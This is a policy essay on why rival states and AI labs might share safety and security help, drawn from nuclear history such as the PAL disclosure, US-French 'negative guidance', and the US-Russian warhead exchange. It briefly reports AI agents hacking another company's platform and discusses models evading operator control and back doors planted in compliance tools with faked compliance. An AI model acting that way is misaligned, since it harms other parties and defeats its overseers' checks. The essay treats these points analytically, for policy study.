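# Security and safety assistance between rival AI developers in different states

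## Why a state or firm would help a rival's AI programme

Safety and security assistance between rivals is help that one developer of a dangerous technology (the donor) gives another (the recipient) so that the recipient's programme has fewer accidents and is harder to steal from. The two continue to compete, and either may be a state or a company. In artificial intelligence (AI), the help could range from a published research method to equipment for guarding a data centre. The practice is older than AI. In the 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic information about the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites this as a case of a leader sharing technology in its own interest.

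A leading state or firm can have an interest in helping a rival because an AI failure can harm parties other than the one that caused it. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, hacked Hugging Face, another company's platform for open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, published that September. Both companies are American, so the incident caused no dispute between governments. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese laboratory, Washington would have had to decide quickly whether the hack was an accident or an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue more generally in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that no state has an interest in a rival losing control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people,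 so every state has a reason to share methods that prevent it.

The methods shared with a rival to make its AI safer or more secure may also make its systems work better. Sheehan (2026) observes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that the two countries each regard AI as critical to a contest for supremacy. From that standpoint, a donor may spend resources on helping a rival and then face a stronger competitor.

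### Safety, security and accounting

The vocabulary comes largely from the nuclear field. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says in its *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) that nuclear safety means achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, while nuclear security concerns criminal or intentional unauthorised acts, such as theft and sabotage.

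A safety measure makes accidents or unintended behaviour less likely. In a nuclear reactor, for example, control rods can move rapidly into the core and shut it down. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a technique that reliably lowers the risk of a system copying and improving itself without human approval.

Security measures, such as the PAL, prevent theft, sabotage or unauthorised use. The PAL's nearest AI counterpart is protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without needing the researchers or computers that produced it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common technical standards for guarding weights while keeping their own arrangements confidential.

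Accounting means keeping a checked record of where dangerous items are and how much of them exists. IAEA inspectors verify that states have declared the nuclear material covered by their agreements, which can be measured by weight. Two kilograms of unirradiated plutonium are enough for the highest of the agency's three categories. In AI, the things to count are chips, training runs and copies of models. One useful quantity is training compute, the number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A method for proving how much compute a training run used would be an accounting measure, and Bucknall and colleagues think research on it is unlikely to make anyone's AI more capable. AI is harder to count than plutonium because a copy of a model weighs nothing, and Rendall and colleagues note that it is also harder to count than planes and missiles.

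The IAEA concedes that there is no exact distinction between safety and security, and in AI the boundary is, if anything, less clear. An evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, may cover both the ability to design a pathogen (a worry about malicious users) and a tendency to evade its operator's control (a worry about the model). The distinction is still useful because advice on safety tends to reveal how a donor trains its models, while advice on security tends to reveal how it guards them.

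### The rivals in December 2026

The main rivals are American and Chinese developers, backed by their governments. The American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, and the leading Chinese ones include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai (also Zhipu) and Alibaba. The gap between the two groups keeps changing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, after Artificial Analysis had changed its method, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports those scores and puts the Chinese lag at up to nine months.

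The number of rivals may matter more to a donor than how well their models score. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American frontier developers against a changing group of dozens in China. A safeguard that one Chinese laboratory adopts leaves the others unchanged, so helping a single firm privately achieves rather little.

Relations are poor, partly because of distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of malicious distillation campaigns against American models. Beijing called the charge groundless. Distillation requires many answers from the stronger model but no theft of its weights, so a donor has reason to be careful even about giving access to a finished model.

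China, as well as the United States, could be a donor. American research on technical safety clearly led Chinese research in January 2025, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), but all three of China's AI regulations at that time required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers were still discussing. The research group Concordia AI found that the monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, as reported in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Chinese developers' practice seems to lag behind this research, as only five of ten leading developers had published safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year.

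### From publishing a method to working inside the programme

The lightest form of help is to publish a method that anyone, including rivals, can use. This requires no negotiation, but the donor learns nothing about what recipients do with the method. Setting standards requires more contact, since both sides must agree on a text. Standards mostly codify what the parties already know, so Bucknall and colleagues rate them among the less risky areas for cooperation, though they note that states and companies often shape standards to their own advantage.

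A donor can give advice to a particular recipient. For example, an expert might explain how a laboratory tests its models for dangerous abilities, either in official talks or in a track II dialogue, where participants do not formally represent their governments. A donor can also warn a rival about a threat or an accident, as the United States and China would do through the notification system for AI incidents that Washington proposed to Beijing in September 2026. Supplying equipment, such as tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights, is a larger step because the recipient has to install something the donor made. Working inside the rival's programme goes further than supplying equipment.

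Bucknall and colleagues use a simpler division, between coordination and collaboration. In coordination, the parties pursue common goals independently and in parallel, as when 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement on AI in Seoul. In collaboration, they work jointly, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they tested models together. Assistance does not fit neatly into either category, because it can run in only one direction and the recipient need not share any goal with the donor beyond avoiding an accident.

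A workable boundary for help "short of direct involvement" is that the recipient's own staff design, train and run the system, and the donor has no continuing access to unreleased models, code or training runs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing an independent evaluator inside the laboratory, with an employee's access while a model is still in development. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, an interview from September 2026, notes that Chinese rules give no independent outsider such a role. Amodei's purpose is oversight, not aid to a competitor, but a donor's expert with that access in a rival's laboratory would be directly involved in its programme, whatever the job title, and so would an engineer who helped tune the rival's model.

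A technician who delivers a lock and leaves has not crossed the boundary, and neither has an inspector who counts chips on agreed days. Equipment that needs regular repairs or software updates is a harder case, because each service visit gives the donor access again.

### What the donor wants and what it fears

The most obvious motive is to protect oneself from harm that crosses borders. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites two other scholars' example of a cyberattack that shuts down much of China's manufacturing, which would have worldwide effects similar to the COVID pandemic's. An American donor that helped China prevent such an attack would be protecting its own supplies.

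A state or firm might also help a rival in order to prevent theft by third parties. A criminal or terrorist group that cannot train a powerful model might steal one, and would presumably look for the worst-guarded copy in any country. This motive matters for models whose weights the developer keeps private. Many Chinese developers release their weights openly, so nobody needs to steal them, and help with those models has to come before release to be useful. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a risk evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

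Donors also want fewer false alarms. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about a rival's tests and guardrails will assume it has given up on safety in order to win. Contact between experts provides some of the missing knowledge. Sheehan expects officials to notice whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, which is evidence of competence but not of good faith. He does not expect them to believe one another's promises. Rendall and colleagues add that sharing safety methods signals a wish to avoid a race, though the signal is probably weak if the donor gives up nothing by sharing.

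Companies may have commercial reasons to help a foreign competitor. They sometimes depend on it in their supply chain, or need their products to work with its products to stay in a market.

However, a state or firm may fear that helping a rival will make it stronger, and RAND gives examples of how this could happen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, can instil Communist Party ideology as readily as American values. A test of a model's offensive hacking skill can also be used to train that skill. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of advanced chips. RAND accepts that there is truth in the objection that capable Chinese researchers will find most of these things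 anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be important, particularly if progress speeds up.

Sheehan is willing to tolerate some leakage. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. The numbers are illustrative, and the test would be hard to apply because measurements of AI capabilities are, according to Rendall and colleagues, imprecise and often off target. It still seems better than asking whether a technique adds any capability at all, which would rule out much safety research.

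Joint safety work can leak secrets even when it does not transfer AI capability. Researchers estimating how an AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, and in a joint project the rival would acquire it too. A government that has just accused six Chinese firms of malicious conduct will also have trouble explaining to its voters why it is helping them. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called for a slowdown on safety grounds but also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world.

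### What the recipient fears

The first worry is spying, and American advocates of dialogue have done little to dispel it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued in July 2026 that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They offered this as a reason to hold talks, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say very little in them. Physical inspection makes the problem worse, because an inspector checking chips in a data centre may learn about the hardware's weaknesses and the building's security systems.

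A recipient must also consider back doors, which are hidden features that let whoever planted them control, disable or spy on a system. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could plant one in shared infrastructure, or even in the tools for checking compliance, and then fake its own compliance. They suggest developing the compliance tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

Dependence is a slower danger, because a laboratory that builds its protection around a donor's equipment is exposed if the donor later withdraws it. Chinese developers have had a similar problem with chips. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because tighter American rules reduced its access to advanced processors, and DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

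A suspicion about motive underlies these fears. The Korea Times reported in September 2026 that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to China's state television network, had cautioned that safety talks might become another way to hold back Chinese technology. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for AI to always remain under human control and, in the same remarks, opposed "overstretching the national security concept". China Daily, a state newspaper, nevertheless published an article in November 2025 that held up joint work on nuclear material security by American and former Soviet laboratories as a model for sharing the science of AI safety without sharing rules.

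### Is help wise, is it feasible, can it be checked?

Whether an offer of assistance is wise depends on how much it reduces danger, how much it strengthens the recipient, and how the recipient responds, since better safety measures may encourage faster development. Whether it is feasible depends on the technology and the people involved. Early permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. RAND attributes part of the American success with the Soviet Union to a history of contact between experts, which the United States lacked with China and Pakistan.

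The recipient needs to be able to check that the help contains no back door, and the donor needs to be able to check that the recipient is not diverting it from its agreed purpose. The Open Skies Treaty, which the United States and Russia have both left, addresses a similar problem between rivals. It allows unarmed surveillance flights over members' territory, and the observed country may inspect the aircraft beforehand to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors, or may supply its own aircraft. Comparable methods for AI hardware were at an early stage when Bucknall and colleagues surveyed them in April 2025.

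## The 1960s and 1970s: American advice to the Soviet Union and France on weapon safety

The United States invented the PAL because it was uneasy about its allies' access to American nuclear weapons. By about 1960 it had placed these weapons with NATO forces in Europe, and some were already loaded on aircraft with foreign pilots in the cockpit. American inspectors visited an airfield in Germany where the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist in the party, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

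### From a combination lock to a lock inside the weapon

The first PALs were three-digit mechanical combination locks. Some blocked the space into which the crew had to insert a firing component, some interrupted an electrical circuit, and others closed off the arming mechanism. Four-digit locks followed, which let two people each hold half the combination. For missiles, designers then developed an electromechanical switch, which the crew operated by plugging in a portable device and entering a short code. The people guarding the weapon received the code only when someone higher up decided to release it.

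This scheme can be explained to an outsider in a sentence or two. A coded switch prevents the crew from arming the weapon unless they enter a code that is kept elsewhere. Explaining this does not reveal how the warhead produces its explosion. A country that can build a nuclear weapon can also build such a switch, but it may not have thought of adding one, or may not be convinced that it is worth the trouble.

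The early locks were also weak. They used three-digit codes, so a thief trying one combination every ten seconds could get through all 1,000 in under three hours. The thief could also wire around the lock, because designers had simply attached the first PALs to the weapon's circuitry. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California began work on a system that would make the weapon unusable if anyone interfered with the lock, and by 1964 they had shown that it would work.

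The PALs that came out of this work sit deep inside the weapon. Some weapons also have a protective skin, and piercing it damages the weapon beyond repair. The codes have six digits, except in one type that uses twelve, which gives a trillion combinations. After too many wrong entries, the weapon disables itself and has to go back to the factory for reassembly. Some versions accept several codes, so a commander can unlock a group of weapons with one message or let a crew rehearse with a code that unlocks nothing.

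Advice on this kind of lock is much harder to give. The lock is part of the warhead, so a donor could hardly explain how to build one without discussing how the warhead is put together. A donor that described how its own weapons respond to tampering would also help anyone trying to defeat that response.

American weapons have separate mechanisms against accidents. A "strong link" is a switch that isolates the firing system and closes only when it receives a particular signal. A "weak link" is a component, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature, that fails early in a fire and leaves the weapon unable to detonate. The pattern of the signal is usually unclassified, whereas little about how the later PALs work has become public. Secrecy matters more for PALs because they guard against thieves, who could exploit a published design, rather than against accidents.

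### What the missile crisis changed

President Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, dated 6 June 1962, committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces. The work was far from finished when the Cuban missile crisis began that October. Some weapons in Europe had locks, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission.

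Soviet control over the weapons in Cuba also depended on orders. General Pliev, the Soviet commander on the island, had no authority to use nuclear weapons on his own, because Defence Minister Malinovsky had declined to sign an order granting it. During the crisis Malinovsky sent two cables forbidding any use without authorisation from Moscow. The warheads were stored away from the missiles. These safeguards held, but they would have done little to stop an officer who chose to disobey.

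The Kennedy administration was struck that the Soviet Union never put its missile forces on full alert. Dan Caldwell, a political scientist who reconstructed the episode in the journal *Survival* in 1987, wrote that the administration attributed this partly to Soviet leaders' lack of confidence in their own command procedures. Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, therefore decided to tell the Soviet leaders about the PAL. The two men apparently believed that firm control by the civilian leadership in Moscow was in both countries' interest.

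### How the idea reached Moscow

A press article mentioned the locks in 1961. On 19 December 1962, John McNaughton, one of McNamara's assistants, deliberately disclosed the American system, describing it in general terms to an international arms control symposium at the University of Michigan.

The Pugwash conferences brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War, much as a track II dialogue does now. The 1963 conference met in Dubrovnik from 20 to 25 September, and its proceedings, Pugwash (1963), list three Soviets and three Americans on the organising committee. According to reports that Caldwell cites, American scientists explained the PAL to their Soviet colleagues there with the administration's approval. The idea was also passed on at a meeting in Chicago that year.

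The United States gave this advice in a public speech, so it did not have to negotiate with the Soviet Union, wait for a reply, or hand over any hardware, drawings or codes. In return, it got no Soviet promise to install locks and no agreed way to check whether the Soviet Union had done so.

In 1965 a presidential committee on nuclear proliferation, chaired by Roswell Gilpatric, recommended that the United States consider helping Britain, France and the Soviet Union with safety devices for their weapons. The censor deleted another item from the published text, and a committee member's recollections suggest that it was the PAL. Sidney Graybeal, an American negotiator, said that the United States was also ready to offer information about PALs during the talks that led to the 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war. The Soviet side showed no interest, so the Americans did not provide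 it.

One objection to the policy was that a Soviet leadership more confident of its control might keep more weapons on high alert. American experience lends this some support. The armed forces resisted PALs for a long time and accepted them largely because they could disperse locked weapons in a crisis, out of reach of an enemy attack, without losing control over their use. The administration's own reading of October 1962 also supports the objection. If doubts about control had helped to keep Soviet missiles off full alert, removing those doubts would remove a reason for restraint. A PAL makes each weapon less likely to go off without orders, but it cannot prevent a launch that the leadership orders by mistake, and a force on high alert leaves leaders less time to discover the mistake.

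### Did the Soviet Union copy the lock?

The Soviet Union seems to have adopted similar devices. Stephen Meyer, an American specialist on Soviet forces, judged in 1985 that the Soviets had fitted PALs to their shorter-range nuclear weapons and comparable mechanical and electronic locks to their strategic ones. By one American account, Marshal Tolubko, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces, wrote in the 1980s that modern Soviet missiles had automated functions like those of a PAL. According to the same account, he also acknowledged that his country had received the early American information.

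The Soviet Union received the information and adopted locks at some point afterwards, but this does not prove that the disclosure caused the adoption. Roughly two decades separate McNaughton's speech from Tolubko's remarks. The Soviet government also had its own reasons to want such locks, since it had sent nuclear warheads to Cuba, thousands of miles away, shortly before the speech. The idea is also simple enough for Soviet engineers to have had it themselves. The government's lack of interest in the later American offer could mean that it did not care about locks, already had them, or did not trust the source. The disclosure may have brought the locks forward by some years, or helped Soviet officials who already wanted them to argue their case, but the public evidence is not enough to settle either point.

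The existence of a lock also does not show that anyone uses it properly. American commanders reportedly set the unlocking code at intercontinental missile silos to eight zeros. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, the defence secretary discovered that many American tactical weapons still had no PALs. As late as 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe had only mechanical locks. The United States invented the device and was still slow to adopt it, so a slow or partial Soviet response would not be evidence that the advice had failed.

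The case is therefore stronger evidence about the donor than about the recipient. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) counts it as cooperation on nuclear security during the Cold War and compares it with later cases in which Washington was more reluctant. It shows at least that a government can give a bitter rival a useful security idea without giving away a weapon design. It is less clear that a government could do the same with a security measure as intricate as the later PALs, which matters for proposals to build an equivalent for AI.

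### Safety talks with France

France was an ally, but for most of the 1960s the United States refused to help its nuclear programme. President Johnson's White House made the refusal formal in 1964. Richard Nixon secretly reversed it after meeting President Pompidou in February 1970, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a guide to the declassified American records. In March 1971 Nixon approved what his officials called minimal aid. The United States would help France improve its existing missiles but not develop new ones, and would hold talks on nuclear weapon safety.

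The safety talks were less controversial than the missile aid. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recommended the whole package as a "political gesture to Paris". Some officials also expected to learn more about the French arsenal from the safety talks, as a recipient of such an offer might suspect. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held a hearing in November 1971, where members asked how the talks would affect relations with Moscow. Most of them supported the exchange, according to *Memorandum from Theodore L Eliot Jr. to Henry A. Kissinger* (Eliot, 1971).

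The American letter to the French, relayed in *Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris* (Rogers, 1971), excluded Restricted Data, which covers weapon design, and Formerly Restricted Data, which includes information on storage and safety. American experts could explain the principles of the PAL but not its details, much as McNaughton had done in public nine years earlier, though the Wilson Center points to a loophole that may have let some details through. The talks began in June 1972. The two governments had agreed not to tell third parties about them, but the Americans kept the British informed.

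The wider programme covered performance as well as safety. John Foster, the Pentagon official who ran much of it, reviewed the results at a meeting on 31 August 1973, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The problems he listed included the risk of an accidental missile launch aboard a submarine, and gyroscopes that drifted off target, which forced a submarine to surface and exposed it to attack. Reducing the risk of an accidental launch made everyone safer, but fixing the gyroscopes made the French force harder to destroy. This mixing of safety and performance helps explain why RAND thinks that risk management procedures and incident reporting may be safer subjects for AI talks with China than technical matters.

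### Twenty questions

By 1973 the French wanted help with the warheads themselves, but American law restricted such help. The two sides got around the law with a method that became known as negative guidance. A French expert would describe what his side was considering, and an American would indicate in general terms whether it was on the right track. The Americans nicknamed the method "Twenty Questions", after the parlour game in which one player identifies an object by asking yes-or-no questions. Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, revealed the practice in *Foreign Policy* in 1989 after interviewing more than 100 former officials.

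At the August meeting, Kissinger told Robert Galley, the French defence minister, that the method could be like a seminar, in which the French would present three possibilities and the Americans would tell them which were wrong or too complicated. In September Galley listed his needs, and the top one was help choosing between three designs for the primary, the first stage of a warhead.

Two yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one design out of three, and twenty are enough to pick one out of about a million. The value of yes-or-no advice therefore depends little on how much the adviser says. Scowcroft (1973), in *Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Kissinger that negative guidance was apparently what the French needed most urgently and what would save them the most time and money. An answer can spare the recipient from pursuing a line of development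 that the donor tried and abandoned at great expense.

The Atomic Energy Act allowed the government to give Restricted Data to an ally only if the president determined that this posed no unreasonable risk and that the ally was making substantial contributions to mutual defence. If the French brought their own design and the Americans only criticised it, then arguably no American data changed hands, and Kissinger believed that he would not need the consent of Congress. This argument was weak, because an American who knew from secret tests that a design would fail would reveal some of what he had learned from them by saying "no". James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, told Galley that the United States could "probably" give such guidance without breaking the law, but his department was reluctant to act without a formal presidential decision.

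It is uncertain when the French got the guidance they asked for. By the end of 1974 the proposal was dormant, and in 1975 Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a senior Kissinger aide, told them that the White House had not approved it because it feared violating the Act. Burr (2011), in *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help*, finds that the declassified papers confirm the discussions but do not show when the guidance became available. Ullman's sources were sure the Americans gave it, and he thought the collaboration was probably most intense under President Carter, a period for which the Wilson Center had few records.

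Negative guidance appeals to rivals because the donor does not have to reveal its own design. The recipient's engineers build and understand the equipment themselves, so the recipient need not worry that the donor has hidden a back door in it. An AI developer could review a competitor's plan for guarding model weights in this way, saying only that one part was inadequate.

The French case is a poor test of whether rivals would accept the method, however, because the recipient had to reveal so much. Galley offered to show the Americans all of France's atomic data and called this a sign of great trust in Foster. Before a Chinese laboratory could learn anything from an American one, or vice versa, it would have to reveal where its own defences were weak.

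The recipient also has to trust the adviser's answers. Kissinger told colleagues privately that he wanted to make Galley "drool" while giving him nothing for a time, and that he hoped to use the aid to play France off against Britain. He seems to have meant to limit what he shared rather than to lie, but a hostile adviser could call a good design bad, and the recipient might need years of testing to find out. This is less of a danger with a security plan, because the recipient can hire its own experts to attack the system and check whether the criticism was correct.

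A donor also needs to control what its own experts disclose. Ullman's interviewees admitted that nobody really knew what American scientists told their French colleagues over lunch and dinner once they had permission to talk. Galley had promised that the help would leave no written trace, which suited two friendly governments that wanted to keep it secret. Rivals would probably want the questions and answers in writing, so that each side could check what its own people had disclosed.

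## 1988 to 2010: How American and Russian laboratories checked warheads without revealing designs

American advice on PALs reached the Soviet Union through speeches and conferences. The laboratories that designed the two countries' nuclear weapons had no direct contact until the late 1980s, when a dispute about measuring underground explosions brought them together.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. By 1988 neither country had ratified it, because they could not agree on how to check the limit. The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, a method that measures how fast the shock wave spreads using a cable buried near the device. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* explains that the shock wave initially moves faster in a larger explosion. The Soviet Union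 preferred seismic measurements, which are less intrusive because the instruments can be far away. The two governments agreed to try both methods on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

### Two explosions and a filter

The Joint Verification Experiment consisted of one American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and one Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Teams from both countries measured the yield on site at each test, using their own equipment. The results gave the two governments enough confidence in the methods to agree on verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which came into force in 1990.

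The Soviet hosts worried that a cable close to a nuclear device would pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion as well as the shock wave, and the pulse can carry information about how the device works. They found this worry hard to explain, because saying exactly what the Americans might learn would have given away some of the secret. The two teams found that the sensitive information was in the high-frequency part of the pulse, which they did not need to measure the yield, so they filtered it out. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of the weapons institute at Snezhinsk, tells this story in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), a collection of participants' recollections. The later devices for checking warheads also discard whatever information the inspector does not need.

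Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Both delegations included intelligence agents, as the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) records, and the Soviet visitors made workers at the Nevada site uneasy. The scientists still kept in touch, and Mikhailov later became Russia's minister of atomic energy, with the authority to approve much closer cooperation.

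### The warhead exchange

In December 1992, Russian specialists visited Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, to discuss a storage building for nuclear material. They also asked informally for a separate conversation about taking warheads apart. Russia was dismantling large numbers of them and expected problems that could slow the work. The Americans passed the request to Washington and received no reply.

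The laboratories went ahead on a small scale. Roger Hagengruber, a vice president at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, set aside $1 million for work with the Russians. By the end of September 1993 the two sides had 40 projects under way, worth about $500,000 in total. At their first meeting, in Ekaterinburg in July 1993, they decided they needed a glossary. Russian uses one word, *bezopasnost*, for both safety and security.

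In December 1994, Mikhailov and the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, signed the formal agreement, the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX). It took only three short rounds of negotiation, which Paul White of Los Alamos credits to the trust the scientists had already built. Olga Vorontsova, of the Russian weapons institute VNIIEF in Sarov, recalled that the participants divided information into three kinds: what they could not exchange, what they could share only between American and Russian specialists, and what they could publish. WSSX dealt mainly with the second kind.

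The advice they exchanged included how to remove explosives that have stuck to neighbouring parts inside old warheads. Prising them off is dangerous, and in 2000 specialists from the Livermore laboratory described how they dissolved the explosive with dimethyl sulfoxide instead. The Russians said that the United States "has given us a gift". The advice made an accident less likely without revealing much to either side about how the other's warheads produced their explosions, and the Russians could test it on their own explosives.

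### TOBOS

The most ambitious project under WSSX was a system for monitoring warheads in storage and in transit. It began as AMIS, equipment that tracks the condition of a warhead inside its container. Around 2000 it grew into TOBOS, a project to transfer the technique to the Russian military and test it. The user was the 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defence, which looks after Russia's warheads. Russian specialists tested separate versions for storage sites, lorries and trains at a military research centre in the north of St Petersburg.

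It is unclear how much of the engineering was American. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA, the Russian counterpart to Sandia, says that Russian weapons institutes and companies designed AMIS. Greg Mann of Sandia says that the two laboratories established it jointly. Both say there was a great deal of contact. Sandia was developing its own monitoring system, the T-1, at the same time, and the two laboratories exchanged systems for testing. The tests showed that both systems worked and did much the same job.

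American engineers therefore shared working equipment, test results and their experience of what such a system must do, but not the designs of the warheads the T-1 would monitor. When advice came close to secret matters, they could often give negative guidance instead, as their predecessors had proposed to do with the French. Washington also refused to supply some hardware. After a meeting between Mikhailov and O'Leary, the Russians believed that the United States would provide modern high-speed computers for research on maintaining warheads. The State and Commerce Departments prohibited the transfer, and the Russians resented the refusal for years.

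Russia had good reasons to build its own system even with the T-1 available. The equipment had to fit Russian containers, vehicles and railway wagons. It would also sit next to live warheads and report their location and condition, so a transmitter hidden in it would have been extremely valuable to the United States. Building the system at home gave Russian engineers the tacit knowledge, or know-how that nobody can fully write down, to repair and change it after the Americans had left.

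Sviridov says that the Ministry of Defence installed some of the technologies at its own facilities after the project ended. This is better evidence of adoption than exists for the PAL, but it comes from someone who worked on the project, and he does not say how many sites have the equipment. An AI developer could copy the arrangement by building its own system for guarding model weights and sending a spare unit, with no weights in it, to a rival for testing.

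### How the exchange ended

The two governments renewed WSSX in 2000 and added cooperation on warhead dismantlement, through what White calls a deliberately ambiguous statement. This allowed work on transparency, which meant showing the other side that a warhead had been taken apart. The programme received new money, mostly for arms control, and laboratories that did not design weapons joined. Several of the Americans involved think the programme lost its focus on safety and security as a result.

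The new work also involved more secrets. Confirming that a rival has dismantled a warhead means measuring it, or at least following it closely through the factory, whereas an engineer can explain how to remove explosives safely without seeing anyone else's warhead. Rodion Voznyuk of Snezhinsk recalled that discussions of transparency could not stay general for long, and that the Russian authorities rejected the more specific proposals, including computer modelling of dismantlement. In 2003 they told his institute to sign no new contracts.

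Funding also caused trouble, because Russia was supposed to pay part of the cost but could not afford it in the 1990s. Vorontsova compares the resulting inequality to the sword of Damocles. Lev Ryabev, a former deputy minister, thought there would be suspicion unless both sides benefited. After the agreement lapsed in 2005, negotiators spent a long time on American proposals about liability and intellectual property but did not find a legal basis for new contracts. The laboratories finished their remaining work by 2009.

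These recollections come from people who worked on the programme for years and mostly regret its end, so they probably overstate how well it worked. Their accounts of why it failed are more persuasive, because Americans and Russians separately describe the same drift into sensitive subjects.

### Inside an information barrier

While WSSX was running, the two countries also worked with the IAEA on a harder problem. Both had more plutonium than their shrinking arsenals needed, and they wanted the agency to confirm that material released from weapons did not go back into them. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, notes that this raises no special difficulty once a factory has processed the plutonium so that its properties no longer reveal weapon secrets. But processing takes years, and until it is done, the shape, mass and composition of each piece may be secret. Showing such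 secrets to IAEA inspectors, who come from many countries, could breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear powers to help others acquire the bomb.

From 1996 to 2002, the Trilateral Initiative tried to solve this with an information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the AVNG, the design that American, Russian and IAEA experts provisionally agreed on.

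The host's staff begin a measurement by placing a closed container inside a shielded enclosure with two instruments. One measures the energies of the gamma rays from the container, which differ between isotopes (forms of an element with different atomic weights). The other counts neutrons and records how often they arrive in groups, as they do when atoms split. Both sets of readings are secret because an expert could use them to work out what the object is made of and how much it weighs.

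A computer inside the barrier uses the readings to check three attributes, which are properties the parties agreed on beforehand. The first is the presence of plutonium. The second is a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. A ratio of 0.1 corresponds to about 91 per cent plutonium-239. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, defines weapon-grade plutonium as at least 93 per cent plutonium-239, so weapon-grade material passes by a small margin.

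The third attribute is that the mass of plutonium exceeds a threshold, and checking it requires both instruments. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously much more often than plutonium-239, so the neutron count mainly indicates the mass of plutonium-240. The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, measured from the gamma rays, is then used to calculate the total. If the neutrons indicate 120 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio is 0.06, the container holds 120 ÷ 0.06 = 2,000 grams of plutonium-239, and about 2.12 kilograms of plutonium in total. With a threshold of 2 kilograms, the inspector sees a yes but none of the other numbers.

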